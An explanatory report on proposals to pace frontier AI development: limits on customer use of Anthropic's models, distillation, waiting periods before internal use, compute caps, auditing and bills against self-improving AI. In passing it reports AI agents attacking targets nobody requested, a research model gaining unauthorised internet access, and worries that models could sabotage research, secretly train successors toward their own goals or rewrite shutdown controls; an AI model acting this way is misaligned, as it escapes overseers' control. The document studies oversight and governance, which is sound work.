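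The limits are most likely to affect Chinese developers. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that they might find it "nearly impossible" to use Fable 5 to speed up their own model development. He said this within days of the launch, when there was little experience of how well the limits worked.

### What distillation shows about enforcement

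Distillation is harder to stop than a request for help with training code. A developer can collect useful training material by asking a model thousands of ordinary questions about programming or mathematics, none of which mentions building an AI model. Anthropic therefore uses a separate classifier for distillation.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but The Next Web reports that resellers there offer access for as little as a tenth of the list price.

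The US government took up the complaint. On 8 September three security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). If the agencies are right, years of contract clauses and account bans did not stop it.

People disagree about how much this matters for the pace of AI progress. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), reported that in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. Lambert thinks Anthropic's own accusations have too little detail to be fully believable. He suspects that suppliers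 could completely prevent distillation only by making their models less capable, and so less profitable.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) provides a little evidence about Fable 5 itself. It covers notable misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one case, which involved distillation, used a Fable or Mythos-class model. But Fable 5 was available for only about two of those nine months, and Anthropic chose which cases to publish. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic announced that it had closed off a common distillation technique for new accounts and would do the same for existing accounts when it releases later models. Suppliers can make distillation slower and more expensive this way, but a developer hindered by one supplier can still try another.

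### Limits on everyone except the leader

Some critics objected to the restriction itself as well as the secrecy. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely, and disliked the idea of a company hindering research because it might conflict with the company's own goals. Lambert saw the restriction as partly reasonable safety policy and partly an attempt to entrench Anthropic's lead.

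Anthropic said it worried that Claude would speed up other developers whose models posed similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe the danger was. The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* reports that in the same month Anthropic argued that a slowdown by one company could backfire if less cautious developers carried on. These arguments explain why a company might restrict its customers and not itself, but they hold only if it is more careful than the developers it slows down. They also suit Anthropic's commercial interests. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is entitled to protect its product from competitors whether safety or commercial interest is its stronger motive.

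He does notice a tension in the system card. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 useful enough to rivals to justify a limit, yet concluded that the model fell below its own threshold for dangerous acceleration of research. That threshold is high because a model must be able to replace a large team of leading researchers or dramatically accelerate its work. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its senior staff, but a model can fall well short of the threshold and still give a competitor valuable help.

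Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, proposed the reverse arrangement in a thread that Willison (2026) reprinted. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, and everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier then could not advance, by definition, and that no company could build a dangerous lead. Howard himself does not want to slow AI progress, but he argued that a company that does, and that has the best model, should start by restricting its own staff's use of it.

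The proposal would slow the leader, but the frontier could still advance. If company A has the best model, company B could use it to build a better one. B would then have to stop using its new model for research, while A could start using it. The two could keep overtaking each other indefinitely, with a delay each time while the follower catches up. A company could also keep its best model private to avoid having it ranked, unless the rule covered unreleased models and someone inspected them. The leader would also have to help every other developer, including those with the weakest safeguards, which is what Anthropic was trying to avoid.

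A waiting period on every developer's own newest model would resolve Howard's complaint without forcing the leading developer to equip its rivals. It would also require someone to check how each company's staff use unreleased models.

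## A waiting period before a new model may help build the next

Under a waiting period, a company may finish training a new model but must wait a set time before using it to develop later ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a rule for US law on 30 November 2026 and announced a shorter version at Anthropic the same day. The rule restricts the developer's own researchers, unlike the limits on Fable 5, which restricted customers. It also gives "pacing" a concrete meaning. Twelve days before Amodei's proposal, Leicht (2026) had complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what the word meant or how to implement it.

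### Amodei's two essays

Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One was that AI progress had become much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. He argued that an extra year or two of safety work now, before models reach critical capability levels, could greatly reduce the risk.

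*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement (the use of AI models to build better AI models) and let the government block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their capabilities. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

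The speed limit is a waiting period before a new model may help build the next. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, by the mathematician Häggström (2026), reprints Amodei's passage on it, which describes a spectrum of AI involvement in building AI. At one end, AI companies use models to write code that filters data, as they have for years. At the other, a future model builds its successor, which builds the next, and no human intervenes or understands what is happening. Amodei wants a principled line between the two. He would make companies wait 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen the period substantially. He compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

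Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it to help build the next. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the wait may get longer. Safety and security staff can use the model in the meantime, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

### Which models must wait, and for what work

Amodei's rule would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", but he does not specify how to measure capability or which model to compare it with. If a regulator compared each new model with the best one anywhere, only the leading company would have to wait, and the others could catch up. Comparing it with the same company's previous model instead would make every frontier developer wait.

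A company could also avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps. Suppose a regulator treats a gain of five points on some capability index as significant, and a company produces successive versions that each gain four. If the regulator compares each version with the one before, none has to wait. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, closes this gap by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait. The second version is then eight points ahead and must wait. Models below a minimum capability level would be exempt.

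It is also unclear when training ends, because developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and keep training after the main run. In annawang's proposal, the company sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, and the waiting period for that checkpoint starts on the day of filing. The wait would be 10 days at first and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear when many agents work together, take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

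Deciding which work counts is harder. Amodei's rule would forbid using the model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". That clearly includes designing a new training method. It is less clear whether it includes generating data that a later model might learn from, or making existing models cheaper to run, since the savings can pay for research. For a related rule on compute, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a broad test in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which counts any work that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety. They admit that such work is hard to define precisely.

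The word "future" leaves another gap. Much of today's training consists of a model attempting tasks and learning from its scores, so a model can improve a good deal without helping to build any other. annawang would allow this training during the wait, because blocking it would give companies a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. Blocking it would also let better algorithms accumulate unused, so progress could jump when training resumed. Each improved checkpoint would have to complete its own wait before staff could use it.

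### The nine-month version

In August, before Amodei's essays, AI Futures Project proposed a stricter rule: only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could do or assist AI research. This wait is three to four and a half times as long as Amodei's. The rule would also cover every model, so nobody would have to decide which improvements are significant. The group would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop those exemptions if companies abused them.

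Slowing progress is only one purpose of this rule. A model that can sabotage research or secretly train its successor to share its goals would get the chance to do so months later than it does now. Companies would also have reason to release models to the public before their own researchers could use them, which would give society more time to respond. Anthropic, by contrast, has paused general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its researchers may therefore be working with a model that the public cannot yet use.

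AI Futures Project also thinks the rule could appeal to people who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development. If the doubters are right, a nine-month-old model will be almost as useful as a new one, so the rule will have little downside.

### How long the delay would be

Members of AI Futures Project have used the group's own model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the delay to two milestones: AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

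| Milestone | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60-day wait only) |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, he assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which he acknowledges is generous. Amodei's rule would apply only to significant improvements, and Congress is unlikely to pass anything by then, so the real delay would probably be shorter. The 14-day figures assume that Anthropic keeps to its policy throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. All the estimates depend on one model of how much AI contributes to research, and there is little data to test it against.

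The delays are modest because researchers keep working during the wait, using the best model that has already completed its own waiting period. METR's pilot, in which Fable 5 cut eight hours of work to about 4.4, gives a rough idea of the loss. At that ratio, 14 days of work with the old model achieves as much as 7.7 days with the new one, so the company loses about 6.3 days. If the new model makes researchers 10 per cent faster, the company loses a little more than one day.

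The loss recurs with every new model, and it matters more as models arrive faster. If a company needs 180 days to get from one model to the next, a 14-day wait adds at most 8 per cent to the cycle. If AI shortens the cycle to 30 days, the same wait adds up to 47 per cent. These upper limits assume that no useful work happens during the wait. With a loss of 6.3 days, the increases are about 3.5 and 21 per cent.

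If the waiting period is longer than the time between new models, researchers fall more than one model behind. With a 60-day wait and a new model every 30 days, the company finishes two more models before its researchers can use the first. With a nine-month wait at the same pace, they would be nine models behind. A fixed waiting period therefore has little effect while progress is slow and a larger effect if the software link accelerates.

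Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Both views can be right, because Anthropic may release a model six weeks later relative to its competitors, but its researchers keep looking for better methods in the meantime, and the next model can use whatever they find. Amodei said the delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and it may be well worth it for those purposes.

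### Checking that a company waits

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators because forbidden and permitted work look alike from outside a company. These evaluators come from an outside organisation but work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. He called them the key to verifying any commitment on pacing and compared them to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to the idea in September and has begun working with such evaluators. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that Amodei wants the law to require them at every frontier company, because he thinks people will otherwise have little reason to believe a company's safety claims.

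Evaluators would need records to check. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log everything that runs on their chips. When staff use a model, the log would include the time, the model, the amount of text processed, usually a transcript, and links to any research jobs that resulted. Each research job would have a record of the code, the data, the person responsible and the agent that started it. An evaluator could then search for every research job that the new model started during its first 14 days.

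Executives could still lie, and staff could mislabel work or run it on chips outside the logged system. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error in reported compute to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That error would do little harm to a cap on research compute, but it could undermine a waiting period, because a new model may need very little compute to produce one good idea.

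Safety testing complicates a waiting period, because a company has to ask a model to do some AI research to find out whether it can, and a good answer may be an improvement the company can use. Evaluators could insist on old or artificial problems, but the results might then be a less reliable guide to what the model could do with the company's real code.

Outsiders would also have to trust the evaluators, as they must with METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. A public statement that the company had kept to its waiting period could be much shorter than such an assessment and would reveal fewer secrets. Outsiders would have more reason to believe it if a false statement had legal consequences, which is why Dean and Larsen suggest that companies include compute reports in their financial disclosures.

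### What the wait costs a company

During a waiting period, the company keeps all its chips, and the rule still lets it sell the new model. The company mainly loses research speed, and it also has to pay for auditing. Anthropic's other measures are probably more expensive. Pausing general release delays revenue, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, including several of its most senior people in capabilities research, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

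Anthropic had been a public company for less than two weeks when Amodei announced the plan. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the gap between the 14 days he adopted and the 60 to 90 he recommends as a sign of pressure from investors. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading in a volatile stock is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that shareholders considered a 14-day wait a serious drawback.

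### Limits that developers already place on internal use

Frontier developers had rules on automated research before anyone proposed a waiting period, but most of those rules depend on what a model can do. In June, Mythos 5 was below Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration of research, but by November Anthropic said it had reached that threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its highest threshold for self-improvement at fully automated AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If the threshold were reached, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

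Such thresholds let a company work at full speed until it crosses them, and the company usually judges for itself whether it has. A waiting period requires less judgement, because anyone with the records can count the days. But it gives less protection if the tests find a problem, since the company may use the model on day 15 whatever the results. The two rules can be combined, so that the threshold determines whether staff may use a model and the waiting period ensures time to test it.

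OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes that pause and a new requirement to review a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI paused in response to particular problems and decided when to resume, whereas a waiting period applies to every covered model, even if nobody has found a problem with it.

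A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they too had delayed their next flagship model. They called for "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and for proof of adequate safeguards at each new threshold.

### Too short, self-serving or one-sided

Häggström finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He calculates that if an AI nobody can stop is six generations of Claude away, the policy would delay it by 84 days. This assumes no progress during each wait, so the real delay may be shorter. Gould and Bostock estimate a 37-day delay to superintelligence. Both delays, and the 126 days from a 60-day wait, fall far short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

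Amodei replies that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Lifland considers the 14 days useful practice and welcomes the 60 to 90 days as a first step, but wants more. Larsen and Dean (2026), also at AI Futures Project, estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a 15 per cent cap on the compute used for capabilities research would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate such a cap as equal to a waiting period or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since the cap slows research at once and the wait has more effect later.

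Other critics suspect Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means using regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks applied the term to Amodei's November plan. Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts this accusation. His proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small start-up would not have to wait or pay for evaluators. The suspicion is more plausible in the case of a company about to catch up, which would have to start doing both just as it became a serious competitor. A waiting period alone does little to protect the leader, and it would help the followers if regulators compared each model with the best one anywhere.

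The remaining objection is that competitors would not wait. Anthropic's policy binds nobody else, and the day before Amodei announced it, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Häggström thinks Anthropic should adopt the longer wait anyway, because a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. Amodei would prefer a law that binds all US companies, but it would not bind China, which he estimates is rarely more than six to twelve months behind.

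In the Forethought paper *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) replies that the more important US advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more of the research, extra chips mean more AI researchers and more experiments. A waiting period leaves that advantage intact, because US companies can keep using their chips. Parrack considers how the argument could fail, for example if China pooled its compute and the US could not, or if export controls broke down.

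A 60-day wait leads to a modelled delay of about four months, which is shorter than Amodei's estimate of the US lead. The year or two he wanted for safety work could use up that entire lead. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, and that the US therefore probably needs an agreement with China.

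## Capping the compute spent on AI research

A compute cap restricts how many chips a company's researchers may use, unlike a waiting period, which restricts their choice of model. In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed a cap that would require a frontier company to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least about 25 per cent for safety research whose results it publishes. That would leave at most about 5 per cent for capabilities research, which aims to make the company's models more capable.

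The percentages are only examples. The group would start the safety minimum at about 5 per cent, so that companies would do little harm if they spent it all on capabilities, and raise it once the rules worked. A government agency would test each company's models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimums if progress stayed too fast.

### Publication in place of judgement

An auditor can count chip-hours without deciding whether an experiment is dangerous. Every frontier company also faces the same percentage cap, so officials can't easily use the rule to favour or punish particular companies.

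The safety minimum again requires someone to judge what counts as safety research. AI Futures Project would avoid most of this judgement by requiring companies to publish the work they do with their safety compute. A company that used that compute to find a better training method would pay for the chips and then have to give the method to all its competitors. The auditor would mainly check that the company had published its results and code. The deterrent is weaker for discoveries that save money, since a cheaper way to run models still cuts the discoverer's costs after everyone has copied it.

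Publication could also make the safety research less useful. A company that has to publish its code may keep its best algorithms out of safety experiments, so the results may not apply to its real models. AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let them ask auditors for further exceptions.

Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR researcher, describes a much stronger version, in which outsiders could see nearly everything a company's own researchers see. METR currently has to explain in advance why each question bears on risk, and companies can redact their answers. This openness would let researchers at rival companies spot violations. But it would also destroy very valuable intellectual property and much of the US lead over China, which is why AI Futures Project would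 limit publication to safety research unless there is an international agreement.

### A company that goes from 50 units to 5

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for capabilities research, 45 for customers and 5 for safety research. This split is close to reality, since research took about 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. To comply with the cap, the company cuts capabilities research to 5 units and gives customers 70 units, 56 per cent more than before, and safety research 25, five times as much as before.

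The increase for safety could be larger still. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports a company estimate for one week. If research still took 60 per cent of all compute, safety had less than 4 per cent of the total, and a minimum of 25 per cent of the total would increase that about sevenfold. Finding good projects for that much compute could take a while, which is another reason to start with a low minimum.

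Five units is still enough to train a large model. If final training runs take about a tenth of research compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, the company used to use 5 of its 50 units for them. It could train another model of the same size, but only by giving up all its experiments and automated researchers. If it kept using a tenth of its research compute for final training runs, a run that used to take three months would take thirty.

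A percentage cap also allows more research as the company grows. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips, data centres and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, 5 per cent of the company's compute would equal today's 50 units in about 20 months. A cap set at a fixed number of chips would not loosen this way, and a tax on research compute would let the company decide how much to use.

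### How much a tenfold cut slows progress

One published estimate, made with a modified version of AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, is that cutting research compute tenfold would slow progress by a factor of about six (80 per cent interval 3.5 to 8).

The estimate compares two versions of a company that has just reached some milestone. In both, compute and labour stop growing. In one, the company also loses 90% of its research compute, with the cut spread evenly across experiments, automated researchers and final training runs.

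The pace of progress at first falls tenfold, because the company trains with a tenth of the compute. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, though more slowly. These make the remaining compute go further, so the pace partly recovers. It doesn't recover completely because a company with fewer chips needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, and by the time it has found them, it has used up more of the easy ideas.

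The size of the slowdown depends on two numbers. Let research effort be proportional to compute^λ, and let the same percentage improvement take S^β times as much effort once software is S times as good. A k-fold cut then makes progress slower by a factor of

k^((λ + β)/(1 + β)).

With the illustrative values λ = 0.6 and β = 1, the exponent is 0.8, so a tenfold cut in compute makes progress 6.3 times slower. The slowdown would be about fourfold if ideas hardly got harder to find (β near 0) and would approach tenfold if they got harder extremely fast.

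AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent of compute directly on capabilities. The cut in the example would then be effectively fivefold, and the same exponent gives a 3.6-fold slowdown.

The evidence for these inputs is thin. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current speed of software progress, and the figure for how strongly research depends on compute comes from a poll of AI researchers. The estimate also treats training as one continuous run. Companies sometimes have to restart from scratch, which is harder with few chips, so the true slowdown may be somewhat larger.

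Real companies would also keep buying chips, which greatly changes the result. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives a model in which the length of the tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of research compute. A percentage cap would lower research compute once without changing its growth rate, so in this model progress would slow for a time and then return to its old pace. The lasting delay would be the time research compute takes to grow tenfold, which is 20 months at fourfold growth a year and 25 months at threefold.

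Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not labour, limits the search for better algorithms, which rules out an acceleration driven by AI researchers alone. If such an acceleration is possible, a cap in force when it began could matter far more than a 20-month delay suggests. The same calculation gives a delay of 13 to 16 months for a cut from 66 to 15 per cent. Dean and Larsen get a similar delay of about a year for a 15 per cent cap that starts in January 2027. They expect a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up a more lasting regime.

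### Ways around the cap

Serving customers can contribute to AI research, because a company with millions of users collects their conversations and could train its next model on those conversations. AI Futures Project would forbid this training, while Dean and Larsen would count any customer traffic used for it as capabilities research.

AI Futures Project also proposes a ban on buying AI-generated data, but this would not cover all research done on other people's chips. Two capped companies could pay to use each other's models for research, and each would record the work as serving a customer. Dean and Larsen worry most about companies using outside compute and mislabelling work, because a company can gradually start doing both without anyone explicitly lying.

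A company that expects a cap can also generate training data in advance and use it for months after the cap takes effect. Longer notice would let it stockpile more data.

Engineers at a capped company could still make its algorithms more efficient. If they tripled that efficiency in a year, the company's 5 units of compute would do the work of 15.

Mislabelling is hard to prevent because the boundary of capabilities research is unclear. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They exempt some work to leave room for safety research and outside access, but would rather count too much than too little. They also ignore activities that use hardly any compute. If the definition still proved too hard to apply, they would drop the exemptions for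 narrow safety work and narrow product development.

### What auditors could and couldn't see

Dean and Larsen's audit starts from the company's log of everything that runs on its chips. The company converts its use of different chips into a common unit, and AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into categories. The company publishes each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research. An outside auditor checks the result. In their invented example, a company without a cap spends 66 per cent of its compute on capabilities and 19 per cent on customers. After a reallocation, those shares are 20 and 51 per cent.

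Some of this compute would stay hard to inspect. Certain customers pay for a service in which the company keeps no record of their text, so an auditor would see how much the model processed but not what it was for. Compute that a partner uses on the company's behalf might never enter the log. (Chips in secret sites are mainly a problem for international agreements.)

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method would not hold up against a company under strong pressure to cheat. They expect stronger auditing to have an error of 6 per cent, which could still matter. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company capped at 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent, and one capped at 5 per cent could be using 11 per cent, more than twice its allowance. A very tight cap would therefore need better auditing than a moderate one.

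Technical checks could help verify the share of compute that serves customers. An auditor could rerun a sample of the answers a company's models produced to confirm that certain chips only run approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying mostly on such checks. Checking training is harder, but it would allow some training to continue, which a 5 per cent allowance requires.

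Within one country, the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce a cap. Fist and colleagues, in a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), say domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology. The legal authority is less certain. A reader who commented on AI Futures Project's proposal objected that no existing US statute mentions compute allocation, and that the Defense Production Act exists to make factories produce more, not less. The reader expected an enforceable rule under a new law to take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Readers also noted that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it once an audit began to constrain training. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right to enter.

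### What companies and customers would lose

A capped company keeps its chips and can rent more of them out. In the example, it sells 70 units of compute instead of 45, so its revenue rises unless the extra supply lowers the price by more than 36 per cent. A fall that large seems unlikely soon. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an informal estimate that the world's capacity to produce AI output is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) found in April that even record spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand.

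The main drawback of a cap is that better models would arrive later, as would any medicines or other products they make possible. A company would also fear losing to uncapped rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to competitors if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement, and that it won't slow down alone. On that reading, Anthropic would accept a cap only if its competitors had to accept one too.

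Some economic modelling suggests taking compute for safety from customers rather than from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) simulates a company that divides its compute between customers, capabilities and safety. Moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cut the simulated probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent when the starting risk was lower. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research reduced the probability by at most one more percentage point.

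This is awkward for a proposal that gives customers more compute and gives capabilities researchers much less. But Gan's regulator is not allowed to delay any capability beyond a deadline, which limits how much a slowdown could achieve. The initial probabilities are also assumptions. The simulation gives a good reason to fund safety research early, but it provides little evidence about a long slowdown.

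### A cap that waits for a threshold

IFP would have experts specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them, rather than impose a cap now. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute from that research to serving customers, developing applications, or making AI and society safer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would write the guidelines in advance. AI progress could still be much faster than it is today.

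IFP also sets five criteria for any policy in this area. A fixed 70/25/5 split meets some of them better than others.

| IFP's criterion | How a fixed 70/25/5 split compares |
|---|---|
| Target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm | Poorly, since it limits all capabilities research |
| Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible | Well, since customers get more compute |
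| Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely | Partly, since safety research has other uses but new products come later |
| Avoid disadvantaging careful companies and countries | Partly, since it binds US companies alike but not foreign ones |
| Avoid creating a regulator that is likely to be misused | Fairly well, since fixed percentages leave officials little discretion |

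A threshold would improve the first and third rows, but it would require a judgement that a percentage avoids, and companies could dispute whether they had crossed the threshold while research continued. AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits should begin once a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI. Its members' median estimates for when a company will reach that threshold range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive limits today, though all favour a moderate trial. One of their worries about waiting is that a company may have passed a more dangerous threshold by the time everyone agrees it has reached this one.

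### When the cap ends

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an older analysis of limits on training compute, argues that two conditions must hold for progress to catch up later, as critics of such limits often say it would. The limit must end suddenly or companies must evade it, and companies must then be able to regain the lost ground quickly. A limit could end suddenly if, for example, a court struck it down or a government repealed it after an alarming advance by a rival country.

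AI Impacts thinks companies are unlikely to catch up completely. Companies learn from each training run how to do a larger one, so a company that skips a step will probably do the next one less well. Slower progress also means less revenue, less investment and weaker AI tools for research.

These arguments are weaker for a cap that lets companies keep selling and buying chips. Suppose the company in the example grows from 100 units of compute to 400 during a year under the cap. It has 20 units for capabilities research, but if the cap disappears overnight, it can again use half of its compute, or 200 units, for that research. AI Futures Project calls such unused capacity "dry tinder" and considers it a greater danger under a long international agreement than under domestic rules. A limit on building data centres would leave less of it.

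Lifting the cap gradually would reduce the jump. If the allowed share doubled every six months, it would take about 20 months to rise from 5 to 50 per cent. But the same political pressures that might end the cap early could also cut this schedule short.

### Caps or safety cases

For the long run, AI Futures Project prefers a system based on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a company's work is safe enough to continue. Several outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's operations over the coming period, and the law would set a maximum. In the group's example, the maximum is a 1 per cent chance per month of an irreversible AI takeover. With three companies at that limit, the combined risk would reach about 40 per cent in 17 months. The group admits that this is enormously high, but its example assumes a 75 per cent risk without any slowdown.

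A good safety-case system would slow companies when the danger was greatest. A constant cap causes most of its delay earlier, when models are weaker and less useful for safety research. Safety cases also reward precautions other than delay. If a company caught a model trying to give its successor the wrong goals, assessors could insist that the company stop using that model, whereas under a compute cap the company could keep using it as long as it stayed within the cap.

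This approach depends heavily on the assessors. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a hostile government could use a subjective risk score to punish a company. An assessor looking one month ahead might also give a company little credit for safety research whose benefits come years later. A compute cap is cruder, but it could start sooner, and a breach would be easier to prove.

The safety researcher Evan Hubinger would rather block companies from using risky models internally, as part of a system of risk assessments, than reallocate compute. In reply, elifland and romeo, who consider caps at least as good, said they would support whichever policy proved much more feasible.

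Both approaches need similar records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even rules that never mention compute depend on audited accounts of how companies use it, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Anthropic has already published a snapshot of its compute allocation, and a government could require such accounts from every frontier company before choosing between caps and safety cases.

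## Proposed laws against self-improving AI

Two bills announced late in 2026, one in Congress and one in California, would temporarily forbid using AI to help build better AI. A third would limit how fast this may happen by writing compute caps and waiting periods into California law. All three target recursive self-improvement, a phrase with no settled legal meaning. A company can follow a loosely worded voluntary policy in good faith, but a law that can send people to prison must define in advance what it prohibits.

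### A federal ban with criminal penalties

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced the Human Control Over AI Act on 28 September. The public details come from a summary he gave to CNBC, described in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026). The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve. It would also ban models that rewrite their central goals, or their containment and shutdown controls, without human involvement. Companies could resume the banned activity once federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had approved it.

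The agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would license training and deployment, and independent auditors inside each company would report to it directly. Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment would commit a crime, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. That last offence might not cover the software link, because "deploy" could mean only release to the public. A company that used a self-improving model only for its own research might then commit no crime.

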